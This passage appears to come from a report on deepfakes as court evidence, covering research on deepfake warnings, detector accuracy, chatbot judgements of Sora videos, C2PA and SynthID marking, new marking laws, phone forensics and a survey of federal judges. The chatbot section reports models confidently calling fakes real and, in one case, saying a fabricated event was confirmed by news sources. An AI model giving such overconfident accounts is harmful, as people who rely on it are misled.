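None of these experiments tested judges or mock jurors. Tan and colleagues explicitly say their sample represents neither group, and 98 percent of their volunteers' written reasons were originally in Chinese. Jurors also deliberate, whereas the volunteers worked alone. One juror may notice what the others missed or talk them out of a correct doubt.

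*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports the nearest thing to a jury experiment. In it, 75 people received a specific warning that a video was fake, then watched the video, a deepfake bearing on the guilt of a man called John Carter. Another 100 watched a control video that gave no information about his guilt. The people who saw the deepfake, and knew it was one, gave an average rating close to "maybe yes" on whether he was guilty, while the control group's average was near "impossible to say".

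A later study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, added a voiceover that either undermined or supported the supposed witness in the video. Discrediting the witness did not make the warning more effective. Participants rated an invented case online, without a judge's instructions or deliberation. But the result suggests a problem for a system that lets jurors watch a disputed clip before deciding whether it is real, because the clip may still partly influence them after they decide it is fake.

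### Does crying "deepfake" work?

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured what a politician gains by calling genuine evidence fake. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians (two Democrats and two Republicans) had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In two of the experiments, some people read about the remark and others watched it on video.

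The researchers then randomly varied the politician's response, which they had written. In some versions he said nothing. In others he claimed the story was false and stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In others he claimed it was false and blamed his opponents, a strategy the researchers call oppositional rallying. Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to him.

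Both kinds of false claim worked against written reports. The appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.24 in its repetition, and oppositional rallying raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of readers opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 percent for one who called the report fake.

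The appeal to uncertainty failed against video in both experiments. Blaming opponents failed against video in 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues could not explain the change. The second experiment came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22 to 8 percent.

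This is mildly reassuring for courts, since a recording seems harder to deny convincingly than a written account. But the data predate tools that generate realistic video from a typed description, and the only denial that worked against video came in the later experiment. The denials were also worded differently. Politicians accused on video said the clip was a deepfake, while those accused in writing said the story was untrue, which may be easier to believe.

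The experiments measured support for politicians, which can rise even if people still believe the scandal, whereas a jury decides whether an accusation has been proved. The effects on belief were inconsistent. Jurors have no party loyalty to a man accused of throwing a punch outside a bar, so blaming opponents would probably help him less than it helps a politician. But he has one advantage over a politician, because the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and a little uncertainty may be enough to acquit him.

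### How detection software learns, and why it fails

To build a detector, a developer collects thousands of files and labels each one real or fake. A neural network turns each file into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the errors. The developer then tests the network on files held back from training. The network often does extremely well if these files come from the same generators and photograph collections as the training files.

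Training rewards detection software for using any difference between the real and generated images it is shown. The difference may be a faint repeating pattern that one generator leaves in its pixels, or an accident of how the images were collected, such as all the real photographs having come from one website that saved them in the same way. Images from a new generator can lack the pattern, and new photographs can lack the traits of that website's files, so the software's scores can become less reliable than they were in the laboratory.

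Compression similarly reduces detectors' accuracy, even on videos from a generator they were trained to recognize. Messaging apps and social networks shrink a video by discarding fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. Many of the traces that detectors rely on are in that detail, and compression adds patterns of its own. If the bystander outside the bar sends her clip to a friend through an app, and the police get it from the friend, a detector trained on clean files is examining a video quite unlike its training data.

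*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested freely available detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, mostly on social media. The files came from 88 websites and contained 52 languages. The detectors had done very well on older tests but did badly on these files. Their average AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. GenConViT, the best of the three main video models, fell from 0.96 to 0.63. The audio model AASIST fell from a nearly perfect score to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

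Commercial products did better. As of December 2024, the best of them correctly classified 78 percent of videos, 89 percent of audio files and 82 percent of images. The audio figure is probably too high, because commercial detectors helped determine some of the labels they were tested against. When the researchers could not trace a recording to its source, they labeled it fake only if they could hear something wrong with it and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake.

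The detectors were less accurate on some kinds of recordings that matter for evidence. The free video detectors were 31 percent less accurate on videos where AI had altered only some of the faces, and 17 percent less accurate where it had altered something other than a face. Background music made audio detectors miss many more fakes, even after the researchers had retrained them on part of the new collection. Retraining helped overall. It raised GenConViT's accuracy on video to 75 percent, almost level with the best commercial product, which suggests that up-to-date training data matters more than a secret method.

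Chandra and colleagues estimated that human forensic analysts would reach at least 90 percent accuracy, higher than any product they tested. They inferred this from how often their own labellers agreed, but two analysts can agree and both be wrong. The comparison with software was also uneven, because the analysts searched the web for original footage, read fact-checks and compared clips with full-length versions, while the software had only the file.

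Older detectors also did poorly in more recent tests. Tan and colleagues ran three, dating from 2020 to 2023, on their 1,200 fake exhibits. One caught 9.2 percent, another 1.2 percent and the third, UnivFD, none. Chandra and colleagues had also tested UnivFD, on their 2024 images, and it labelled practically everything fake, including almost every genuine photograph. A different threshold for calling an image fake might have improved its results somewhat, but a user with a single disputed picture has no way of knowing which threshold to choose.

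*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews several newer benchmarks. In one, from the identity-checking company Sumsub, simple changes in quality defeat most of the freely available detectors. Leading detectors do little better than chance on another, Chameleon, which consists of images that had already deceived people.

Some developers report much better results. In the quiz study by Roca and colleagues, Microsoft's team says the detector it was building was more than 95 percent accurate on both real and AI images. That may well be true of the test images, which came from generators the team knew. *Authenticity in Courts* (2025), a brief from Northwestern University's Roberta Buffett Institute, gives the view of people who run a detection service for journalists. It describes most automated detectors, especially those for video, as unreliable. It says audio tools show more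 promise, but forgers have begun adding noise to evade them. The brief followed a meeting of about thirty judges, court administrators, lawyers and scholars, at which the judges stressed that detecting deepfakes should not be their job.

### Asking a chatbot

A litigant who cannot afford an expert might ask a chatbot whether a video is real. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, January 2026) reports a test of this by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard made 20 videos with Sora, each presenting a claim known to be false, and removed Sora's visible watermark with a free online tool. It then gave the videos to three chatbots and asked whether each one was real and, in a separate prompt, whether it was AI-generated, for a total of 40 prompts per chatbot.

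Grok failed on 95 percent of the prompts, ChatGPT on 92.5 percent and Gemini on 78 percent. NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure, so a failure did not always mean that the chatbot had wrongly called a fake real. With the watermark in place, the failure rates fell to 30 percent for Grok, 7.5 percent for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. Most of the correct answers cited the watermark, which a person could also have read.

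All 20 videos were fake, so the test could not measure how often chatbots mistake real videos for fakes. A chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly. Tan and colleagues tested both real and fake still images. They gave 1,400 pictures to four models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and none of the models labelled any of the 200 real photographs as fake. But on average the models caught only 44 percent of all the fakes, and 5.9 percent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A verdict of "real" therefore means very little if a picture might have come from a generator that good.

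A forensic detector should give the same score each time it examines the same file, and its developer should be able to show its error rate on files of known origin. A chatbot instead writes a plausible reply, which may combine an impression of the picture, a logo in the corner and web search results. One of the NewsGuard videos showed an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, an event that never happened. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered that the event was consistent with news sources or confirmed by them.

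Chatbots' stated confidence is no guide to their accuracy either. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was right 65 percent of the time when it rated its confidence at five out of seven, but 29 percent of the time when it rated it at seven. The model's explanations for calling a picture real were nearly always stock phrases about natural textures and lighting. All four models rated a fake picture of burnt toast, neatly plated with fresh tomatoes, as real with high confidence. A volunteer judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt toast that way.

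Nine months before OpenAI's policy counsel spoke in Boston, a company spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated." ChatGPT mentioned this limitation in only 2.5 percent of the tests.

Companies dispute some tests of this kind. After Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published one, Google complained that the charity had tested outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers. The same complaint could apply to Tan and colleagues, who also used a developer channel. There is some sign that newer models could do better. Tan and colleagues also ranked pictures by how fake each model's answer and confidence implied they were, ignoring the final label. By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake above a real photograph 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the volunteers.

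### What a positive result is worth

A detector that caught 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 10 percent of genuine files would be better than most of those above. The probability that an exhibit it flagged was fake would still depend on how common fakes were among the exhibits tested, and usually would not be 90 percent.

Take 10,000 exhibits of which 1 percent, or 100, are fake. The detector flags 90 of the fakes. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 genuine exhibits. Of the 1,080 it has flagged, only 90 are fake, which is about 8 percent. If half the exhibits are fake, it flags 4,500 fakes and 500 genuine files, and now a flagged exhibit is fake with a probability of 90 percent. If p is the share of fakes at the start, the general formula is:

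Probability that a flagged exhibit is fake = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Share of exhibits that are fake | Flagged exhibit is fake | Unflagged exhibit is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

The last column matters to a proponent who wants to show that a video is genuine. A clean result from this detector adds almost no evidence when fakes are rare, because the exhibit was almost certainly real anyway. If half of all exhibits are fake, one in ten of those with a clean result is still fake.

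The reliability of a detector's flags also depends on how many of the images it checks are fake. When the best commercial image detector in Chandra and colleagues' study flagged an image, it was right 99 percent of the time, but about 63 percent of the images in that collection were fake. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of genuine images. With the same error rates but only one fake in every hundred images, a flagged image would have roughly a 40 percent chance of being fake.

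An expert might testify that a program rated the bar fight clip "86 percent likely fake". The number could mean several things. It may be the program's raw score, 0.86 on a scale of 0 to 1, which need not correspond to any probability. It may be the program's overall accuracy on some test, which describes the program and not this clip. Or the developer may have adjusted the scores so that 86 percent of the test files scoring 0.86 were fake.

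Only the third is a probability, and it holds only for a collection with the same share of fakes as the test. If half the test files were fake, a score of 86 percent is about six times as common among fakes as among genuine files. A court can apply that ratio to different assumptions about how common fakes are. If one in ten clips like the one in evidence is fake, the score raises the probability that this one is fake to about 41 percent. If one in a hundred is, the probability rises to about 6 percent. A juror who hears "86 percent" will probably take it as the chance that the defendant is telling the truth.

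Nobody can look up the right starting probability that a contested exhibit is fake. Fakes seem to be rare among exhibits in general, but somebody has had a reason to object to a contested one. The reason might be that the clip is fake, or that it is genuine and damaging. The bystander's testimony and the records on her phone matter far more to the starting probability than any statistic about exhibits, and the expert who ran the program usually has no special knowledge of either.

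Running a second program may add less than it seems to. If the four models that Tan and colleagues tested had made their errors independently, about 10 percent of the fakes would have been missed by all four. The actual figure was 39 percent. Detectors trained on similar data may also share blind spots, so when an expert reports that three programs agree, the evidence is not necessarily three times as strong.

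### Applying laboratory results to one disputed clip

Every accuracy figure above depends on the researchers knowing which files were fake. Tan and colleagues made the fakes themselves. Chandra and colleagues had to determine which files were fake, and they discarded those they could not classify. The discarded files are probably the most similar to exhibits whose authenticity is disputed in court, and no benchmark measures how well detectors perform on them.

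A published error rate is most useful to a court when the exhibit resembles the test files. For the clip of the bar fight, an expert could get a closer match by filming similar scenes at night with the same model of phone, sending them through the same messaging app and checking how often the detector flags them as fake. This would give a reasonable estimate of the false alarm rate for this kind of footage. If that rate were 30 percent, the judge would know to give a positive result little weight, regardless of the accuracy the vendor advertised.

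Estimating how many fakes the detector would catch is harder, because the expert must choose which generators to test and the forger may have used another. The forger may also have tried several versions of the clip against the same detector and kept one that passed. Detection rates from past tests do not account for a forger who adapts in this way. A low score therefore cannot establish that the bystander's clip is genuine, though a high score from a detector with few false alarms would be a good reason to examine her phone.

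Laboratory viewers also lacked the other evidence a jury has. Tan and colleagues point out that their volunteers saw no testimony, other exhibits or record of who had held the file. A juror who could not tell a Veo clip from real footage might still notice that the witness who supposedly filmed it cannot describe the street. The volunteers had also been warned that some of the pictures were fake, whereas in court that is often only one side's allegation.

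## Watermarks, signed files and source devices in use

An AI company can watermark a picture when its software generates it, and a camera can digitally sign a photograph when it is taken. Either one saves an examiner from having to guess the file's origin from its appearance. But most photographs offered as evidence have neither a watermark nor a signature, so the examiner has to look for records on the phone or computer they came from.

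### Signed files

The main system for signing files is Content Credentials. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), publishes the standard, and people often use the group's initials for the system too. A Content Credential is a package of provenance data, meaning information about a file's origin and edits. If the bystander outside the bar had a phone that supported the standard, which C2PA describes in an explainer, the phone would do the following when she stopped filming:

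1. It writes a list of statements about the video, such as the time of recording and the model of phone.
2. It calculates a hash of the video and adds that to the list.
3. It signs the list with a private key that only the phone or its software holds.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside organisation confirms whose key it is.
5. It stores the whole package inside the video file.

Anyone who receives the file can check it with software that supports the standard. The software recalculates the hash, tests the signature with the matching public key, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list. If somebody has changed a single pixel, the hashes differ and the check fails. According to C2PA (2025), any organisation that issues certificates can join the trust list if it meets the group's written requirements.

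A second list covers organisations that issue trusted time stamps, which are signed statements that certain data existed at a certain moment. In the bar case, if a time stamp showed that the video existed four minutes after the punch, a forger would have had only four minutes to make it.

Suppose the bystander later trims the clip in an editing program that supports the standard. The program adds a new signed package that records the trim and lists the original clip as an "ingredient". After several edits, a file can carry linked records of its earlier versions. The program also checks the original at the time of editing and records the result, because the edited file usually doesn't contain the original footage needed to repeat the check later. A lawyer who receives only the trimmed clip is relying on that recorded result and should ask for the original.

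C2PA acknowledges that even a valid signature does not show that the scene was real. Its core standard also leaves out the name of the person holding the camera to protect privacy, although extensions can add it.

In one of C2PA's examples, a human rights worker films police violence at a protest, and an organisation removes her details from the footage before using it. C2PA expects the credential to improve the footage's chances of being admitted in court. In a US federal court, the credential would probably help more with persuading the jury than with admission, since the threshold for admission is already low. The other side would still want to question whoever filmed it.

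Few exhibits have such a signature yet. In a February 2026 *Forbes* article, the digital forensic examiner Lars Daniel wrote that Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon had joined C2PA or related efforts, but that the "vast majority" of photographs submitted as evidence carried no provenance data. He did not give a count. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reprinted the article in the agenda book for its May meeting. Companies that have joined may still sell cameras that cannot sign photographs, and bystanders are much more likely to have a phone than a dedicated camera.

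### Hidden watermarks

Provenance data stored alongside a picture can easily be lost when someone takes a screenshot, converts the file to another format or uploads it to a website. A hidden watermark is a change to the picture or sound itself, so it can survive some of these steps.

In one simple method, software uses a secret key to label every pixel +1 or −1 at random. It then brightens the +1 pixels and darkens the −1 pixels by one step on a 256-step scale, a change nobody can see. To read the mark, software with the same key subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the difference by the pixel's label and averages the results. That average is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the pluses and minuses cancel out.

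In a picture with a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 steps, chance shifts the result by only about 0.05, so a result of 1 is unmistakable. If someone crops the picture to 1 percent of its area, chance shifts the result by about 0.5, and a result of 1 is much weaker evidence. The watermark reader must also work out which part of the picture is left.

For images, SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, uses two neural networks trained together instead of a fixed pattern. One makes slight changes across the whole picture and the other detects them. Developers of such systems usually crop, compress and recolour marked pictures during training, so that the networks learn to make changes that survive these edits.

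The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* describes the mark as built to persist through screenshots, resizing and compression. OpenAI is more cautious on its help page, where it warns that compression, cropping, noise and edits can all degrade a watermark and that an audio clip may be too short for a watermark to be read. All of this can happen by accident, and the theorem by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a determined attacker may be able to do more.

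SynthID is a partial exception to Anderson's forecast that science will not be able to detect AI images. It identifies them from the pixels alone, but only because the generator's developer agreed to mark them.

Daniel also considers a database of known fakes, like the ones investigators use to recognise copies of child abuse images. He rejects it because every prompt can produce a new image, so there would always be more originals to add. His objection applies most strongly to a database that outsiders compile after fakes have spread. An AI company could store a fingerprint of each image at creation, and C2PA's standard already allows software to find a lost credential by looking up a file's fingerprint in online storage. This would still cover only images from companies that took part.

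### What OpenAI, Google and Meta attach

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images from DALL·E 3 in 2024, and later added them to images from ImageGen and videos from Sora. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex or its developer channel would also carry SynthID. The company extended SynthID to audio in July, and in October it said it was expanding the work to text in the EU.

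The help page lists both signals for images and SynthID alone for audio. Its table has no entry for video, the kind of exhibit at issue in the bar case. Coverage also varies with the product, the file type and how the user exports the file. OpenAI has put visible watermarks on Sora videos, but NewsGuard easily removed them for its test of chatbots.

Google also uses both systems. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners on transparency tools across platforms. Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to make their voice clones, so a watermark on its output could help a court when a sincere witness has misidentified a voice.

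Meta's *Labeling AI-Generated Images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2024) describes an invisible watermark combined with metadata in a format from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. *Watermarking and Metadata for GenAI Transparency at Scale*, a workshop paper on Meta's approach, also lists visible watermarks and C2PA metadata among the methods that Meta and the wider industry use. On its current help page, Meta says that posts made with its AI tools "may be" labelled automatically or carry a visible watermark, and that not all AI content contains the information needed to identify it.

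Editing software has begun to attach the same data. Adobe announced in *Generative AI content transparency* that from August 2026 it would automatically add C2PA metadata to images, video, audio and text that people generate or edit with AI in its programs. The metadata could expose the inpainted photographs that players in Microsoft's quiz found hard to spot, but only if the forger used Adobe's software and left the metadata in place.

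All these marks depend on the maker of the tool to add them. Someone who runs an image generator on their own computer can often delete the code that adds the mark. A person planning to deceive a court has good reason to do that, or to choose a generator that never added marks.

### Tools that do not work together

Anderson told the judges in Boston that different companies' tools do not work together. The best evidence on this comes from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. In March 2026 it tested whether social media platforms labelled pictures and videos from several AI companies. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) reports the results and explains the failures.

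LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. Whether a platform labelled content from the other companies depended on which format it could read. The table shows three platforms where this pattern is clear.

| Platform | C2PA data from OpenAI | C2PA data from Google | IPTC tag from Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Recognised | Recognised | Missed |
| Pinterest | Recognised | Missed | Recognised |
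| Instagram | Apparently not read | Apparently not read | Recognised on some images |

OpenAI and Google both used C2PA, but in different versions, and Pinterest's software could handle only OpenAI's simpler one. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised only some of Meta's own images, and TikTok and YouTube recognised none of them. The IPTC recommends that every AI company attach both kinds of data. The IPTC has an interest in this recommendation because one of the formats is its own, but the results support it.

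TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). That figure combines users' own disclosures with automatic methods, and it doesn't measure how many AI videos TikTok missed.

Some of these gaps have narrowed since March. OpenAI's images now carry Google's watermark, and OpenAI has formally met C2PA's requirements so that platforms can read its data more easily. But OpenAI's public checking tool looks only for signals from OpenAI's own products. The company said in May that it aimed to support checks across platforms "in the upcoming months", but its help page, updated in the summer, still described a tool for OpenAI content alone. A lawyer who doesn't know which generator made a suspicious picture would have to try one company's tool after another.

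So Anderson was right about the tools, but this problem differs from the one in her forecast about science. Companies could fix it by agreeing on formats and sharing access. Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will.

The mismatch also matters less to a court than to an Instagram user, because a forensic examiner can read a file's C2PA and IPTC data with separate programs, whether or not any platform shows a label. The examiner has a more serious problem if the data has been removed. Indicator's test measured whether platforms displayed a label, but a platform can read provenance data, show a label and still remove the data from the copy that a police officer downloads.

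### What a mark proves, and what its absence proves

A valid camera signature is good evidence that a file is genuine, and an AI company's watermark is good evidence that the company's software handled the file. The absence of either usually proves almost nothing. When OpenAI's tool finds no signal, OpenAI draws no conclusion, because the signal may have been lost or the image may predate it. The file may also have come from another company's generator or from a camera.

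The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a clip is real, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 100 of 1,000 disputed clips are fake and 30 of the fakes still carry a readable AI watermark, then 70 of the 970 clips without a watermark are fake. Finding no watermark therefore lowers the chance that a clip is fake from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

A missing camera signature is even less informative at present. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are fake and none of the fakes are signed. If only 2 percent of the genuine clips are signed, 982 clips lack a signature and about 10 percent of those are fake, nearly the same share as among all the clips. A missing signature would be more informative if cameras signed nearly everything. If 95 percent of the genuine clips were signed, only 145 clips would lack a signature, and 69 percent of those would be fake.

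A missing signature could therefore become real grounds for suspicion, which would be hard on people with old phones and those whose messaging app had removed the data. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust unsigned media, but says it does not want a two-tier system in which people automatically trust such media less.

A positive result can also mislead. OpenAI says a signal indicates that its tools generated or exported the content, and its upload page refers to content "processed by" those tools. Somebody could take a genuine still from the bystander's clip, ask ChatGPT to brighten it and receive a picture with an AI mark. The mark would be accurate, but a defendant might show the jury the brightened copy as proof that the whole recording was fake. The prosecutor would need the original to answer him. OpenAI's tool does not identify who made a file or why, and it cannot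 show whether a marked picture has changed since it was marked.

A camera's signature could lead a court to accept a fake as real. If someone filmed a deepfake playing on a screen, the camera's signature on the recording would be valid. A forger who extracted a device's private key could sign any file.

### Marking laws in California and the EU

Until 2026, marking AI output was mostly voluntary. California and the European Union now require it, although both have changed their timetables. The table gives the dates as of December 2026.

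| Date | Law | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | California | Makers of AI generators | Add hidden marks and offer a free checking tool |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Makers of new AI generators | Add machine-readable marks |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Professional users of AI | Label deepfakes visibly |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Makers of generators already on the market before August | Add machine-readable marks |
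| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Show provenance data and stop knowingly removing it |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders | Add hidden data about each recording by default |

California's AI Transparency Act was due to start on 1 January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it to 2 August and added duties that begin later for platforms and device makers. A second bill, SB 1000, rewrote the rules for AI companies and took effect when the governor signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

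The act used to cover only generators with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) extends it to any generator the public can use in California, with a few exemptions. The hidden mark must identify the company, the system and its version, the date and time, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, and it excludes minor changes such as cropping or adjusting brightness. SB 1000 dropped an earlier requirement to offer users a visible label.

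The free tool is less useful to a court than it sounds because each company's tool has to recognise only content from that company's own system, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* pointed out in August. SB 1000 reflected this limit by changing the name from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool". It also lets a company send users to someone else's tool, which might eventually lead to a shared one.

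The duties that begin in 2027 and 2028 could help courts more, because they apply to genuine recordings as well as AI output. The platform rules cover social media, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. If those companies stop removing provenance data, a clip that police save from social media is more likely to still contain it. From 2028, new phones and cameras must by default record the manufacturer, the device model and version, and the time in each file, as far as technically feasible. People will keep using older phones for years after that.

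Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to make their output detectable through marks that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies and professionals who publish deepfakes must also label them in a way people can notice without special software. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave older systems four extra months to comply with the marking rule, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), so the rule has applied to every covered generator for only a few days.

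Article 50 does not require private individuals to label what they make for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who makes a deepfake to use in his own divorce would probably be exempt, though the company whose generator he used would still have to mark the output. Content made before 2 August 2026 also needs no label.

The EU also has a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the act. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part on marking AI output, and the European Commission (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* makes clear that it adds no duties to those in the act, but it does commit the companies whose representatives spoke in Boston, along with Google, to marks that other tools can read, as far as technically feasible.

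### Examining the phone

Daniel advises courts to examine the source device rather than the file. He writes that this has held up better than any other method in his more than sixteen years as a forensic examiner. It also works on recordings that have no signature or watermark.

An examiner would usually start with the file. Most photographs and videos contain metadata, which may include the camera model, time, location and exposure settings. This metadata can expose a careless forgery, as iPhone metadata helped to do in *Mendones*, a California case. But ordinary metadata has no signature to protect it, and free software can rewrite it.

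The arrangement of the bytes in a file is harder to fake convincingly. Phones and editing programs each store data in characteristic ways, so a clip presented as coming straight from a phone needs explaining if it is structured like an editing program's output. A *Legal Intelligencer* article in the same agenda book argues that manual analysis of file structure is more reproducible than AI detection, because file structures stay fairly stable for decades while detectors keep changing. It adds that discrepancies can have innocent causes, such as moving a file from one storage system to another.

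The phone's operating system keeps records, outside the file, of when each file appeared and which app created it. If the bystander filmed the fight with her camera app, those records should list that app. If she received the clip from a friend or saved it from a website, they might list a messaging app or a browser instead.

The examiner can also check the neighbouring files. Many phones number their pictures in sequence, so the clip should fit between the ones she took before and after it. If it is number 4071, 4070 might show her friends inside the bar and 4072 the ambulance. The examiner can compare the settings and metadata of all three, then check the times against the phone's location data and network logs. A forger would have to make all these records agree, and a backup made the same night might preserve a version that the forger could not reach.

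Messages leave similar traces. Daniel gives the example of a screenshot of a threatening message. A real message should also appear in the app's database, and perhaps in the phone's notifications and backups. If the screenshot is the only trace, he considers that strong evidence that someone made the message up. An examiner would first want to rule out other explanations, such as the owner having deleted the conversation or changed phones.

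These examinations need the source device, which is often unavailable. Daniel says a picture taken from social media, or sent by email with no record of who has held it, is "just pixels" and very hard to authenticate with any rigour. The owner may also have wiped the phone or refused to hand it over. Device examination lacks the kind of test results that exist for detection software. Daniel, who does this work for a living, bases his confidence on long experience and gives no error rate.

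Even a file that has never left the phone may show something the camera didn't record. Daniel accepts edits that clarify existing pixels, such as contrast adjustment or noise reduction. He rejects generative edits, in which software invents detail, as when it "unblurs" a face. If the bystander used an AI feature to sharpen the attacker's features, the face could be partly invented even if the phone's records were entirely consistent. Daniel would allow such a picture as a lead for investigators, but not as evidence of who threw the punch.

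He also concedes that someone can photograph an AI image on a monitor. The phone then stores a new, genuine-looking photograph with the right app, the right file number and a correct time. He says an experienced examiner can often, but not always, spot traces of the screen. This check relies on the picture itself, so it could become harder as screens and cameras improve. Better screens and cameras would not make the location records harder to check. Unless the forger also falsified those records, he would have had to film his screen on that street on the night of the fight.

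## The survey of 931 federal judges

In December 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules asked the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm, to find out how often litigants in federal court challenge recordings as deepfakes. The center consulted Furman and Capra when writing the questions. Its researchers reported the answers in a memorandum of 25 March 2026, which the committee put in the agenda book for its May meeting.

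### Who took part

On 15 January 2026 the center wrote to every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, and to the judges of two specialised courts, the Court of International Trade and the Court of Federal Claims. It left out appeals judges, who seldom decide whether to admit an exhibit. It sent a reminder on 26 January and closed the survey on 30 January.

The survey defined a deepfake as "an inauthentic image, video, or audio created using artificial intelligence" that seems realistic but conveys false information. A forged contract or medical report would not normally count, even if a chatbot wrote it.

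The 931 judges who replied were 45 percent of those invited, which implies that about 2,070 received the survey. That is a good response rate for federal judges. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey in which 112 of the 502 judges sampled replied, or 22 percent.

The last column of the table covers only judges who had never met a deepfake challenge.

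| Court | Replies | Response rate | Had met a deepfake challenge | Favoured amending the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | 449 | 42% | 6 of 447 | 231 of 429 (54%) |
| Magistrate | 299 | 46% | 7 of 299 | 165 of 285 (58%) |
| Bankruptcy | 173 | 55% | 2 of 173 | 85 of 166 (51%) |
| International Trade | 5 | 42% | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Federal Claims | 5 | 22% | 0 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| All | 931 | 45% | 15 of 929 | 487 of 889 (55%) |

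### How many challenges judges had met

The main question was whether any litigant in the judge's own cases had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Fifteen judges (fewer than 2 percent) said yes, 914 said no and two did not answer.

The center then asked the 15 how many challenges litigants had raised in 2024 and 2025. Ten judges reported one, one judge reported two, and four reported three or four. That adds up to 24 to 28 challenges, or about one a month among all the judges who replied. Those four judges reported at least half of them. A single lawsuit with several disputed recordings could produce a cluster like that, but the memorandum does not explain the cluster.

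Thirteen of the 15 were district or magistrate judges. Nine of them had seen challenges only in civil cases, two only in criminal cases, and two in both. A prosecution like the one over the fight outside the bar would therefore be less typical than a lawsuit between private parties.

### What judges would ask of a challenger

Of the 905 judges without experience who answered a question about investigating claims of fakery, 745 (82 percent) said they would first require some initial showing from the challenger.

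Of those 745 judges, 679 described what they would want, and the researchers classified each answer by the least the judge would accept. The largest group, 283 judges (42 percent), wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit. Another 240 (35 percent) would accept an argument that gave a reason for suspicion and went beyond speculation. Twenty-two would require an expert, 17 would require sworn testimony, and 26 would ask the proponent for more information. Another 41 said it would depend on the case, 36 were unsure, and 14 gave answers outside the researchers' categories.

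These answers match Draft Rule 901(c) only in part, although Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* finds them closely aligned with it. To begin an inquiry, the draft would require evidence from which a reasonable person could find that AI had fabricated the item, whereas an argument would be enough for the 240 judges. The center also reported no question about the draft's second step, which would require the proponent to meet the preponderance standard.

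Judges who had faced real challenges were less strict. Eight had required an initial showing and nine had not. (The total is 17 because two judges who skipped the main question answered this one.) If each had been 82 percent likely to require a showing, eight or fewer would have done so only about once in a thousand times, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The cases themselves may explain it, since a judge has no need to demand a showing if the flaw is obvious or the parties resolve the matter themselves.

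Esquire Deposition Solutions warns litigators that simply calling evidence a "deepfake" will not help them in most federal courtrooms. That may be right, but the warning is based on judges' predictions of what they would do in a situation they had never faced.

### Whether they wanted new rules

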